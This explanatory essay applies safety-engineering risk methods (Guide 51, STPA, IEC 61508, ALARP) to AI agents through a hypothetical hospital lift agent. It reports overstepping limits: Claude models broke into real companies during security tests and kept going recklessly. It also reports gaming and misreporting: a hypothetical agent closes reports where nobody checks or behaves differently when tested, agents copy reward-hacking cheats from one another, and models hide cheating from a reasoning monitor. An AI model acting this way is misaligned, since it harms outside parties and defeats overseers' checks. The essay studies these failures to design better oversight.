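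If the agent's disobedience were listed as a hazard, two of the thirteen scenarios in the chat-monitoring study would be easy to misread. In one, the human overseers order the agent to flag every message that contains a certain term. The agent doesn't comply, because the false alarms would overwhelm the staff who check them. The overseers then force the change through, which makes them more likely to miss a real threat. The hazard here is that a threat goes unidentified, and the agent's disobedience was preventing that.

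None of the studies shows that STPA finds more than another careful method would. Mylius identified causes that the safety case sketch had not made explicit, but the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and a second look with any method might have found more. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods could reach similar results. The best evidence Mylius cites about the effort required comes from outside AI safety. Two Google engineers who worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service found defects that, if corrected earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

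Carlucci and colleagues applied two other methods to the same company. With STECA, which looks for gaps in a description of how an organisation intends to control something, they found about 50 items in the public record that needed attention. For instance, the record names somebody who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. With FRAM, which traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up, they found four patterns. In one, permissions, alerts and reviews all become laxer over several months because all three are under the same pressure for productivity. STPA is less suited to finding this, because no single action has to go wrong. But FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade the controls.

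All three studies are paper exercises. Mylius considered only the deployment of the agent and took the list of threats as given. Barrett and colleagues covered only a single control loop in normal operation, excluding groups of AI agents and self-modifying systems, and they leave open whether the approach would work for superhuman AI. In the 2026 study, a language model drafted the 250 scenarios and another instance grouped them, so both the list and the grouping may reflect that model's blind spots. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that other analysts could identify different hazards, and they don't rank their own by severity or likelihood because the necessary data is not public. A Guide 51 assessor could use their list for the third step, identifying hazards, but it provides no data for the fourth, estimating the risk.

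### Four break-ins during tests

Incidents from 2026 show what difference the choice of definition makes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how three Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident.

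The model's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left a connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped once it recognised the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

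In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record with stronger signs that its surroundings were real, its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

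The hazard could have been the open connection, the reckless pursuit of the task, or the two together. The following answer illustrates the two vocabularies and is not Anthropic's own analysis.

Under Guide 51, the hazard was the model, together with its instructions to attack and its tendency to carry on regardless. The internet connection created the hazardous situation by exposing outside systems to the model. In a properly sealed test, the same hazard would have existed but could not have reached anyone. The connection is a weak candidate for the hazard itself, because many AI agents use the internet without breaking into anything.

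It is less clear whether the results are harm under Guide 51. Opus 4.7 deleted some of the company's records, which is probably damage to property, but copying passwords may not be. The OECD's definition avoids most of this difficulty because it treats financial and reputational harm to organisations as harm to property.

For STPA, the state to prevent could be that a model is acting on outside systems without their owners' permission. The open connection and the recklessness are then causes of the hazard, not the hazard itself. Defining the hazard as a connection between an attack exercise and the internet would work for these four incidents, but not for another that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that test, but the testers had deliberately given it access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security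 efforts* (2026) explains. The connection therefore could not have been the state to prevent.

The control structure also includes the people running the tests. Neither Anthropic nor its partner checked every route to the internet beforehand, and nobody monitored the logs in real time, although each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The operators had the same false information they gave the model. Such gaps are easier to find after the event. Thomas describes CAST, STAMP's separate method for past accidents, as a search for the inadequate control that caused them.

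One advantage of the STPA version is that the hazard would have stayed the same when Anthropic changed its diagnosis, and only the list of causes would have grown. An assessor who relied on the July report might have put only the misconfigured test on a Guide 51 hazard list, and would have had to add the models' recklessness in September.

However, naming the hazard this way doesn't establish which cause to deal with first. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. A more cautious model might not have prevented them all, because the research model had already broken into a company by the time it stopped, and it carried on in most of the reruns. Recklessness is also harder to remove than internet access. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models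 still did so about 30 percent of the time. Isolation would make those figures matter less in a test, but it isn't possible when the agent needs the internet for its job.

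## Estimating probability when the source of harm reacts

Anthropic's figures of 80 and 30 percent came from a simulated test. To estimate risk from such a figure, an assessor has to assume that the rate is the same in real use and stays the same when somebody adds a guard. Neither assumption is safe for an AI agent, though engineers can usually make both about a lift brake, which wears at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching.

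### How engineers estimate the risk from a machine

Suppose the hospital fits the lift with a second device that grips the car when the brake slips. With the maintenance agent in charge, the brake slips 0.8 times a year and half the slips injure someone, which is one injury every two and a half years. If the device fails to grip once in 200 slips, the car sinks 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004 times a year. Half of those falls injure someone, so the rate drops to one injury every 500 years.

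*Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), explains how IEC 61508 uses this calculation. The rate of a hazardous event is the rate at which the equipment needs protection multiplied by the probability that the protection fails when needed. Engineers work out how much they must reduce the risk and assign the protective function one of four *safety integrity levels*.

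| Level | Probability of failing when needed (needed less than once a year) | Factor by which it reduces the risk | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often, or continuously) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

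The gripping device, at 0.005, falls in the level 2 band. Some industries exclude level 4 because they consider it unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

The figure of 0.005 depends partly on how often somebody tests the device, because a device that seizes up stays seized until the next test. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), an industry group's workshop, gives the probability for a single device as about λ × T ÷ 2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices and T is the time between tests. This leaves out repair time and any faults the device reports itself. The formula divides by 2 because the device fails at a random moment between two tests, so on average it stays broken for half the interval. With one such failure per hundred years and a test every year, the result is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005.

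In this hospital the agent books the tests. If it books them every four years, because a test might add a fault to its list, the probability rises to 0.02. The device then drops from level 2 to level 1 although nobody has changed it, and the lift injures someone once in 125 years instead of once in 500.

An engineer who knew the real interval could still put it into the formula. It is harder to allow for a brake that slips more often because the device is there. Once the device holds the car, porters may stop noticing and reporting the slips. The agent's list then stays short without any brake repairs, so the agent may wait longer to repair the brake. If slips rise to eight a year, there is an injury every twelve or thirteen years, and the engineer should have used the last column of the table.

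### Random and systematic failures

Engineers can't predict when a particular worn part will fail, but they can often predict how many such parts will fail in a year. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, defines random failures by this pattern and notes that it allows probability calculations. A systematic failure has a fixed cause, so a second copy of the same system would fail in the same way. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives examples in which a mistake in the specification or design makes a system fail when it receives a particular combination of inputs or when an operator enters the wrong data.

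When protective functions consisted only of hardware, functional safety dealt mainly with random failures. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the focus shifted to systematic failures as software took over. Lundteigen writes that reliability figures cannot always include systematic faults, which is one reason IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels as well as probabilities. The level also determines how strictly engineers have to work. For example, the standard highly recommends systematic checks of the error-prone parts of a programming language at levels 3 and 4, but does not recommend them at levels 1 and 2.

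These methods suit AI poorly. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in protective functions. Her reasons include that a trained system's specification is only implicit in its training data and that nobody can review what the system has learned as they would review ordinary code.

When the maintenance agent wrongly closes a report, the failure is systematic, because the cause is the agent's goal. An assessor can still count these failures and find, say, that 1 in 1,000 closures is wrong. Systematic failures can have a rate because the circumstances that trigger them occur at some rate. For example, a program that crashes every 29 February crashes about once in four years. But the assessor can combine the rate of wrong closures with the reliability of a guard only if the trigger is unrelated to the guard, and the agent's trigger could be a gap in the guard.

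### When errors fall where nobody checks

Suppose a supervisor checks the agent's closed reports and misses 1 wrong closure in 10. If the agent's errors and the supervisor's misses are independent, the probability that a report is wrongly closed and the supervisor misses it is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose the supervisor checks every report from the day shift and none from the night shift, when porters file a tenth of the reports. Out of 100,000 reports, the agent wrongly closes 100. If these errors are spread evenly, 10 fall at night and the supervisor misses them. If the agent has learned to close reports that are rarely checked, 90 might fall at night. The agent still makes 1 error in 1,000 and the supervisor still checks nine reports in ten, but she misses nine times as many errors.

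The correct calculation multiplies the agent's error rate by the probability that the supervisor misses an error *given that the agent made it*. That probability is 0.9 here, not 0.1. Planting false closures evenly among the hospital's reports, a common way to test a check, would not reveal the difference. The supervisor would catch nine in ten of the planted errors because they would not follow the agent's pattern.

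Functional safety can account for failures that are not independent. In The 61508 Association's worked example, either of two valves can stop a dangerous build-up of pressure. If the valves fail independently, the example's formula gives a chance of about 0.00012 that neither works. If a tenth of failures disable both valves at once, the chance rises to 0.00105, more than eight times as high. Engineers call that tenth the *beta factor*, and IEC (2010) gives a method for quantifying the effect of such shared failures in hardware. But the method treats the factor as a fixed property of the equipment. In the hospital, the share of errors that escape would probably change within months if the supervisor moved to the night shift and the developer kept retraining the agent.

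The agent need not understand the supervisor's timetable for this to happen. If the developer retrains it whenever the supervisor catches an error, the training discourages wrong closures by day but not at night. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues. A monitor that read a model's written reasoning could detect cheating on programming tasks. After the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

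The supervisor could make the original calculation valid again by choosing nine reports in ten at random to check, after the agent has closed them. The agent could not predict which reports would go unchecked, so she would miss one error in ten wherever the errors fell. Random selection would make her checks independent of where the errors are, so the assessor would no longer have to rely on an assumption about the agent's behavior.

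### What a clean run of tests can show

If an agent wrongly closes a fraction p of reports, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, an assessor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Here, 95 percent confidence means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing all n trials without a failure.

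Three thousand trials without a failure thus put the rate below 1 in 1,000. It would take 300 such trials to show that the gripping device fails less than once in 100 slips, the limit for level 2. At 0.8 slips a year, the hospital would wait 375 years for 300 slips, so engineers would have to provoke them. An AI agent is easier to test this way because a developer can feed it thousands of made-up reports.

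The rule holds only if the trials resemble use. If every made-up report is a daytime report, the developer learns nothing about the night and needs a wider range of tests. A wider range does not help if the agent behaves differently whenever it is being tested. Suppose the agent recognises a fraction r of the n trials as tests and closes no report wrongly in those. The limit then becomes 3 ÷ (n × (1 − r)). If it recognises nine trials in ten, only 300 of 3,000 clean trials count, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no limit, because they would have been clean however the agent behaves in the hospital.

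This can happen without a plan to deceive. Made-up reports may have tidier spelling than a porter's real ones, and the agent may have learned in training that tidy reports are graded. Models can also make the opposite mistake, as some Claude models did when they discounted signs that they had left their security test and reached real companies.

Evidence from actual use avoids the problem, as long as collecting it does not alert the agent. The hospital could send mechanics to check a random sample of lifts whose reports the agent has already closed. But if the agent wrongly closes 1 report in 1,000, the mechanics would need a thousand visits on average to find one wrong closure.

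### Mistakes and adversaries

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind distinguish mistakes, which ordinary safety engineering can handle, from misalignment, which it cannot. In a mistake, the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. With no adversary involved, they write, standard practices such as testing can greatly reduce the risk. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and they name the main driver of that risk as "The AI is an adversary". Their defences borrow from computer security and treat the system as an untrusted insider.

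A footnote extends "knowingly" to an "instinctive" bias that a model has picked up in training, so the maintenance agent's behaviour would probably count as misalignment even if it involves no planning. That classification is right for estimating probability. An agent that closes night-time reports only because retraining never corrected the habit is hardly an adversary in the usual sense, but its errors are still concentrated where nobody checks.

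Security specialists were already arguing about the same multiplication in the 2000s. US methods for protecting infrastructure multiplied *threat* (the probability of an attack), *vulnerability* (the probability that an attack succeeds) and *consequence* (the loss if it does). In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the product leaves out correlations between the three numbers, and that assigning probabilities to an intelligent opponent's actions could mislead because the opponent adapts to new information. Cox recommended predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing the defence accordingly. The US National Academies later cited Cox when they told the Department of Homeland Security that pitfalls in its tools might invalidate some results.

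In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended calculating risk as a product. They argued that an analyst can estimate the probability of an attack given today's defences, then estimate it again after adding a new one. They also thought numbers were clearer than words. In 1951, US intelligence officials called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", but their own estimates of its probability ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

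Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* with an example in which every estimate is correct but the decision is wrong. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from B to 100,000, or the deaths from either attack to 200,000. Since B looks better to the attacker, the defender protects against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, he uses B 60 percent of the time and A otherwise. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000.

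Ezell and colleagues propose repeated estimates but concede that it is next to impossible to know whether a terrorist has noticed a new defence. Repeated estimates are more practical for AI agents. A hospital can give copies of one agent the same reports with and without a new check and count the differences in their responses. However, this count comes from a test rather than actual use, and the hospital would have to repeat the test after every update to the agent.

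### Failure rates that depend on other agents

An agent's failure rate can also change because of other agents, even if nobody updates the agent itself. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

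Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Ninety-four percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated.

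Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These rates would seriously weaken a common safety design, in which three devices vote and the majority decides. If each of three agents fails independently 7 percent of the time, two or more fail together in 1.4 percent of cases. But if the agents see one another's accepted work before the final vote, and Vaid's 94 percent applies, the majority would fail in nearly 20 percent of cases, almost three times as often as a single agent. This is because there is a 20 percent chance that at least one of the three cheats at the start, and at least one of the others then almost always follows. Having the agents vote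 without seeing one another's work would avoid this.

The experiments cover only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The file also contained code that worked, so agents may have copied it as a solution as well as taking its acceptance as permission to cheat. Either explanation undermines an estimate based on agents working alone.

The effect also varied between models. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. The rule of three puts its rate of cheating below about 3.6 percent. But most of the experiments used 14 problems six times each. If the model always behaved the same way on the same problem, there were only 14 independent trials, and the limit is closer to 20 percent.

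### Deciding without a single probability

An assessor who cannot give one figure can often give a range. The reports that slip through cannot outnumber those the agent wrongly closes, whatever it learns about the supervisor's habits. The rate is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, and it is 1 in 10,000 if the errors are evenly spread. If the hospital handles 2,000 reports a year, between 0.2 and 2 slip through each year. If the hospital would want a second check even at 0.2, it does not need to know where in the range the true figure lies. Brown and Cox likewise say that information has no value if it could not change a decision.

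They also recommend choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. In their example, a defender who protects heavily against one attack could still lose a million people to the other, while protecting against both would limit the loss to 200,000. The defender can make that choice without estimating how likely either attack is.

Tests may miss the worst case because real attackers may try harder than testers do. When testing safeguards against human misuse, Shah and colleagues would therefore give the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. The hospital could likewise tell a test agent which shifts the supervisor skips. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed to relate such results to the overall risk.

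The limit of 1 in 1,000 no longer holds if an update makes the agent close far more reports. The assessor can then consider severity alone, based on what the agent's permissions would let it do. An agent that can only reorder visits within a week can delay a brake inspection by at most six days, whereas one that can cancel visits can leave the brake uninspected until it fails. This helps the assessor decide which permissions to grant, but it does not estimate harm-based risk, which also depends on probability. On severity alone, every ordinary lift would seem unacceptable because any lift can cause a death.

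None of these methods should give much weight to a short record without accidents, in line with the warning in ISO/IEC Guide 51. Such a record can prove little even if nobody hides anything. At 0.4 injuries a year, the hospital lift has a 45 percent chance of going two years without one. By the rule of three, two years without an injury would rule out only rates above about 1.5 injuries a year, nearly four times the true rate.

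## Deciding which AI risk is tolerable

With the maintenance agent in charge and no gripping device fitted, the hospital lift injures 0.4 people a year. An assessor who trusts that estimate still has to decide whether it is tolerable, and Guide 51 gives no level to compare it with. In clause 6.2, ISO/IEC instead list four things that can determine the level:

- the current values of society
- the search for the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable
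- the demands that the product has to meet
- factors such as suitability for purpose and cost-effectiveness

The list contains neither "and" nor "or", so it is unclear whether a level of risk has to satisfy all four items. A hospital short of money could cite the last item, while its patients could cite the first. Since the definition of tolerable risk mentions only the values of society, the other three items are probably best read as evidence of what society would accept.

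ISO/IEC say that a tolerable risk should be stated as the acceptable probability and severity of a specific hazardous event. "No more than one broken leg in 500 years" meets this requirement, unlike "as safe as possible." They also call for the level to be reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable.

### ALARP, GAMAB and MEM

Older industries have more definite tests, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes three of them in its list of abbreviations. Two of the three are usually applied to deaths, so suppose that one in twenty of the lift's injuries is fatal and that 4,000 patients use it each year. The lift then kills 0.02 people a year, an average risk of 5 in a million for each patient.

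*ALARP* stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led review, gives the figures for Britain's nuclear industry. A yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next measure is no longer reasonably practicable, which in Britain usually means that its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. If the hospital applied the same limits to each patient, the lift would fall in the middle band. The gripping device would make injuries 200 times rarer, so the hospital could refuse to fit it only if it were extraordinarily expensive.

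*GAMAB* comes from the French for "overall at least as good". European transport regulators use it to require that a new system brings no more risk than the existing state of the art. The lift injured 0.1 people a year before the agent took over, so the agent fails this test. But "overall" can be read broadly. If the agent also looked after the hospital's automatic doors and prevented 0.5 injuries a year there, its supporters could argue that the hospital was safer as a whole.

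*MEM*, or "minimum endogenous mortality", compares a technical risk with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die, which is older children. Railway engineers in Europe usually put that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year and let a new system add at most a twentieth of it, or 1 in 100,000, to each person's yearly risk of death. The allowance is small because everyone depends on many technical systems at once. A lift that adds a yearly risk of 5 in a million would be within the limit.

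The same lift therefore passes MEM, fails GAMAB, and fails ALARP until somebody works out what the gripping device costs, so whoever chooses the test has a large influence on the result.

### Society, the state of the art or the provider

CEN's draft standard for the AI Act bases acceptable risk on the values of society, as Guide 51 does, and on the state of the art, as TR 5469 does. In the introduction, CEN tells providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when they decide whether a system is suitable for the market. The draft also leaves some of the judgment to providers, because the scope clause requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels.

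These judges can disagree. CEN defines the state of the art as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which excludes methods that are still experimental. If the only ways to check an agent's goal are experimental, a provider that sells the maintenance agent without such a check is following good practice, although patients might not want the agent used for lifts until there is a reliable check.

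Clause 4.4 of the draft sets out how providers arrive at their criteria, with general requirements, a process for setting and updating the criteria for residual risk, and a separate process for the *overall residual risk*, which the provider evaluates later under clause 10. Management is responsible for the policy behind the criteria. One annex covers objective evidence for the criteria, and part of another covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, which the draft counts as harm. CEN also notes that consultation helps take different views into account when defining the criteria.

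The overall judgement matters because many small risks can add up. Suppose a provider accepts any hazard that injures at most one person a century. If it assessed hazards only separately, it could accept 40 of them in one system without noticing that together they could injure 0.4 people a year, as many as the lift with the agent in charge.

CEN has a reasonable case for letting the provider set the level of tolerable risk. No single number would suit both a lift and a program that screens job applicants, and ISO 14971 leaves the level to makers of medical devices in almost the same words. But the maker of an infusion pump can compare it with decades of earlier pumps, while the provider of a new kind of agent has much less to compare it with and also profits from a lenient limit. Under the requirement for objective criteria, the provider must write its limit down so that an inspector can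 question it, but the limit can still be lenient.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach for the most advanced models. Under Commitment 4, as artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises it, developers specify criteria for accepting systemic risk, determine whether the model's risks meet them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. CSET explains that the developer chooses the acceptable level of risk but has to define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what the model can do. This prevents a company from relaxing its standards just before a release, though it could still have chosen lax standards earlier.

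The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) does add two constraints. Developers recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They must also include a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, this margin should allow for the model improving after its assessment, tests failing to bring out its full abilities, and people circumventing its safeguards.

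Developers may express their risk estimates in words or numbers. One of the Code's examples pairs a probability of "X-Y%" with "X-Y EUR damage", but the letters are placeholders, and the Code doesn't supply a probability.

### Anthropic's criteria

Anthropic's policy used to be closer to the logic of Guide 51. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

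The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February 2026, dropped the promise to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Version 3.4, still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), explains that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

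Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommended standard for acceptable risk is that the developer make a "strong argument", for example that AI systems with access to sensitive assets will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. This standard includes no probability, and the numbers elsewhere in the policy describe capabilities. One threshold applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

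Every three to six months, the company publishes a report in which it judges whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and a separate trust must also approve. This resembles Guide 51 in weighing risk against usefulness, but the two people who make the decision help run the company that sells the product.

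In February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its risk reports would "quantify risk", but the headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, state the main conclusions in words. Expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that the company had raised one of its risk levels from "very low" to "low" because of the break-ins during security tests.

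Words like "low" can show which way a risk is moving. They are less helpful for judging whether it is tolerable, because a "low" chance of catastrophe could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

Outside reviewers can test a company's reasoning, but without a stated limit they cannot test whether the risk falls within it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined part of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

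Two events in November showed how the policy works in practice. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expected rather than those it had, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company can evidently act cautiously without a numerical limit. But outsiders had no published level of risk they could use to predict the pause, and they still have none for judging when it should end.

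### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Oxford review

Ziosi and colleagues examined several frameworks, including the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. Both companies relied on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI set a series of increasing thresholds, with particular safeguards for each. Google DeepMind also used safety cases. Meta used its thresholds more to decide when to withhold a model from release or stop developing it.

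The review's main criticism is that such thresholds are used as proxies for risk but don't specify the probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, by contrast, the regulator rather than the manufacturer sets a maximum probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

A capability threshold would not capture what makes the maintenance agent dangerous. Two hospitals could run identical agents, equally good at predicting which inspections will find wear, while only one has an outside inspector test the brake every month. Their patients would face very different risks, even though both agents would be on the same side of any capability threshold.

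Developers still have a good reason to use these capability thresholds. Probability estimates are unreliable when the source of harm reacts to tests and safeguards, but a model that cannot help make a weapon will not do so, whatever its goal. This reasoning applies only below the threshold. Once a model has the ability, someone has to decide whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, which requires setting a tolerable level of risk.

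Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies measure marginal risk from different starting points, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If the starting point moves, the total risk can grow without anybody noticing. Suppose the maintenance agent's developer accepts any update that raises injuries by no more than 10 percent over the previous version. After ten such updates, injuries could be about 2.6 times as frequent (1.1¹⁰). GAMAB would not allow this because it permits no increase. Anthropic's policy partly guards against such growth by committing the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

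Few companies explain how they combine separate risks into an overall judgement. They could use a weighted sum, a method the review mentions, but it is hard to choose weights for deaths from a weapon, money lost to fraud and violations of privacy. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. Under the EU Code it does, because every systemic risk must be acceptable before release. This is simpler than adding unlike harms together, but it would let through the 40 small hazards, since each passes on its own.

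### When the average hides who gets hurt

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman and William Widen object to judging safety by total risk alone. A fleet of self-driving cars might kill fewer people than human drivers do and still be unacceptable because, for example, it shifts the danger onto pedestrians or drives recklessly in some situations.

The hospital lift illustrates the problem of unfairness. Its average risk of 5 in a million passed MEM. But suppose 50 long-stay patients, whom porters take to treatment every day, make half of the journeys. They then bear half of the 0.02 deaths a year, which gives each of them a risk of 2 in 10,000. That is twice the British nuclear limit and twenty times the MEM allowance. The other 3,950 patients each face a risk of about 2.5 in a million.

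Guide 51 answers this fairly well. Its procedure calls for assessing each group of users separately, so an assessor who followed it would probably find the 50 patients. Averaging over everyone would be a mistake, and the definition of tolerable risk doesn't require it.

Recklessness is harder to accommodate. An improved agent might schedule repairs so well that the lift injures only 0.05 people a year, half as many as before any agent took over. But one night it might close a porter's report that the brake has just slipped, because an inspection would lengthen its list, and the next patient would be hurt. The hospital could truthfully tell the family that the lift is safer than it used to be, but few families would accept that as an excuse, just as few courts would accept a driver's otherwise perfect record as an excuse for running a red light.

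A defender of Guide 51 could argue that the values of society include a dislike of recklessness, so society would tolerate less risk from this agent. This is partly right, but a lower limit on risk can't distinguish reckless conduct from careful conduct, because Guide 51 defines risk only by the probability and severity of harm. Lowering the limit from 0.1 injuries a year to 0.04 would rule out the agent, but it would also rule out a careful mechanic with the same record. The sounder remedy is to add a rule about conduct that applies however low the average injury rate is, such as forbidding the agent to close any report of a slipping brake without an inspection.

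### Catastrophes without precedent

People have lived with lifts, cars and power stations long enough to show which risks they will accept, but no AI system has yet escaped human control and caused a catastrophe. A critic can therefore argue that society has no established level of tolerance for this risk that an assessor could consult, and that a developer who claims to meet the values of society is really reporting its own values.

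One reply is that the limits set for familiar risks apply to each person's risk of death, whatever the cause. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one researcher's personal estimate, not company policy. If a 10 percent chance were spread evenly over a century, each person's risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the level that British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable and a hundred times the MEM allowance. Anyone who believed the estimate could therefore reject the risk using existing limits.

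This reply is limited because the estimate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction, and because AI might also prevent deaths, for example by finding new medicines. But limits for individual deaths leave out what is worst about everyone dying at once, so the tolerable chance of that is presumably lower than the sum of the individual risks would suggest.

Before a disaster happens, public consultation can also show what risks society would tolerate. Britain's published limits for nuclear risk grew out of a public inquiry into a planned power station at Sizewell, where objectors could question the experts. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to involve the public in the decision through panels of people with different interests. Such a panel could at least decide whether to aim for a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million per century, which no company can settle by testing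 its model. A panel in one country would still be deciding for people in others, since a catastrophe of this kind would cross borders.

The objection remains strong in one respect, because ISO/IEC expect the tolerable level to be reviewed as knowledge improves, and in most industries much of that knowledge comes from accidents. A hospital can lower its risk limit after an injury, but nobody could correct a limit after human extinction. This favours a lower limit at the start and a judge with no stake in the release. Anthropic now judge their own models, but they write in the policy they use for this that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems, and which of those arguments are adequate.

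## Removing the hazard, guarding against it, or warning users

In the last step of Guide 51's procedure, the assessor must reduce any risk that is not tolerable. Clause 6.3.5 ranks the possible measures by priority: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. *Inherently safe design* means removing a hazard or reducing a risk by changing the product itself rather than adding protection to it.

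ISO/IEC Guide 51 puts design changes first, guards second and warnings last because a measure built into the product is likely to keep working. Experience shows that even well-designed guards can fail and that people can defeat them, and users may not follow the information they receive. Designers should therefore add a guard when changing the design cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough. They must not use a warning as a substitute for a design change or a guard.

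### Three steps for the hospital lift

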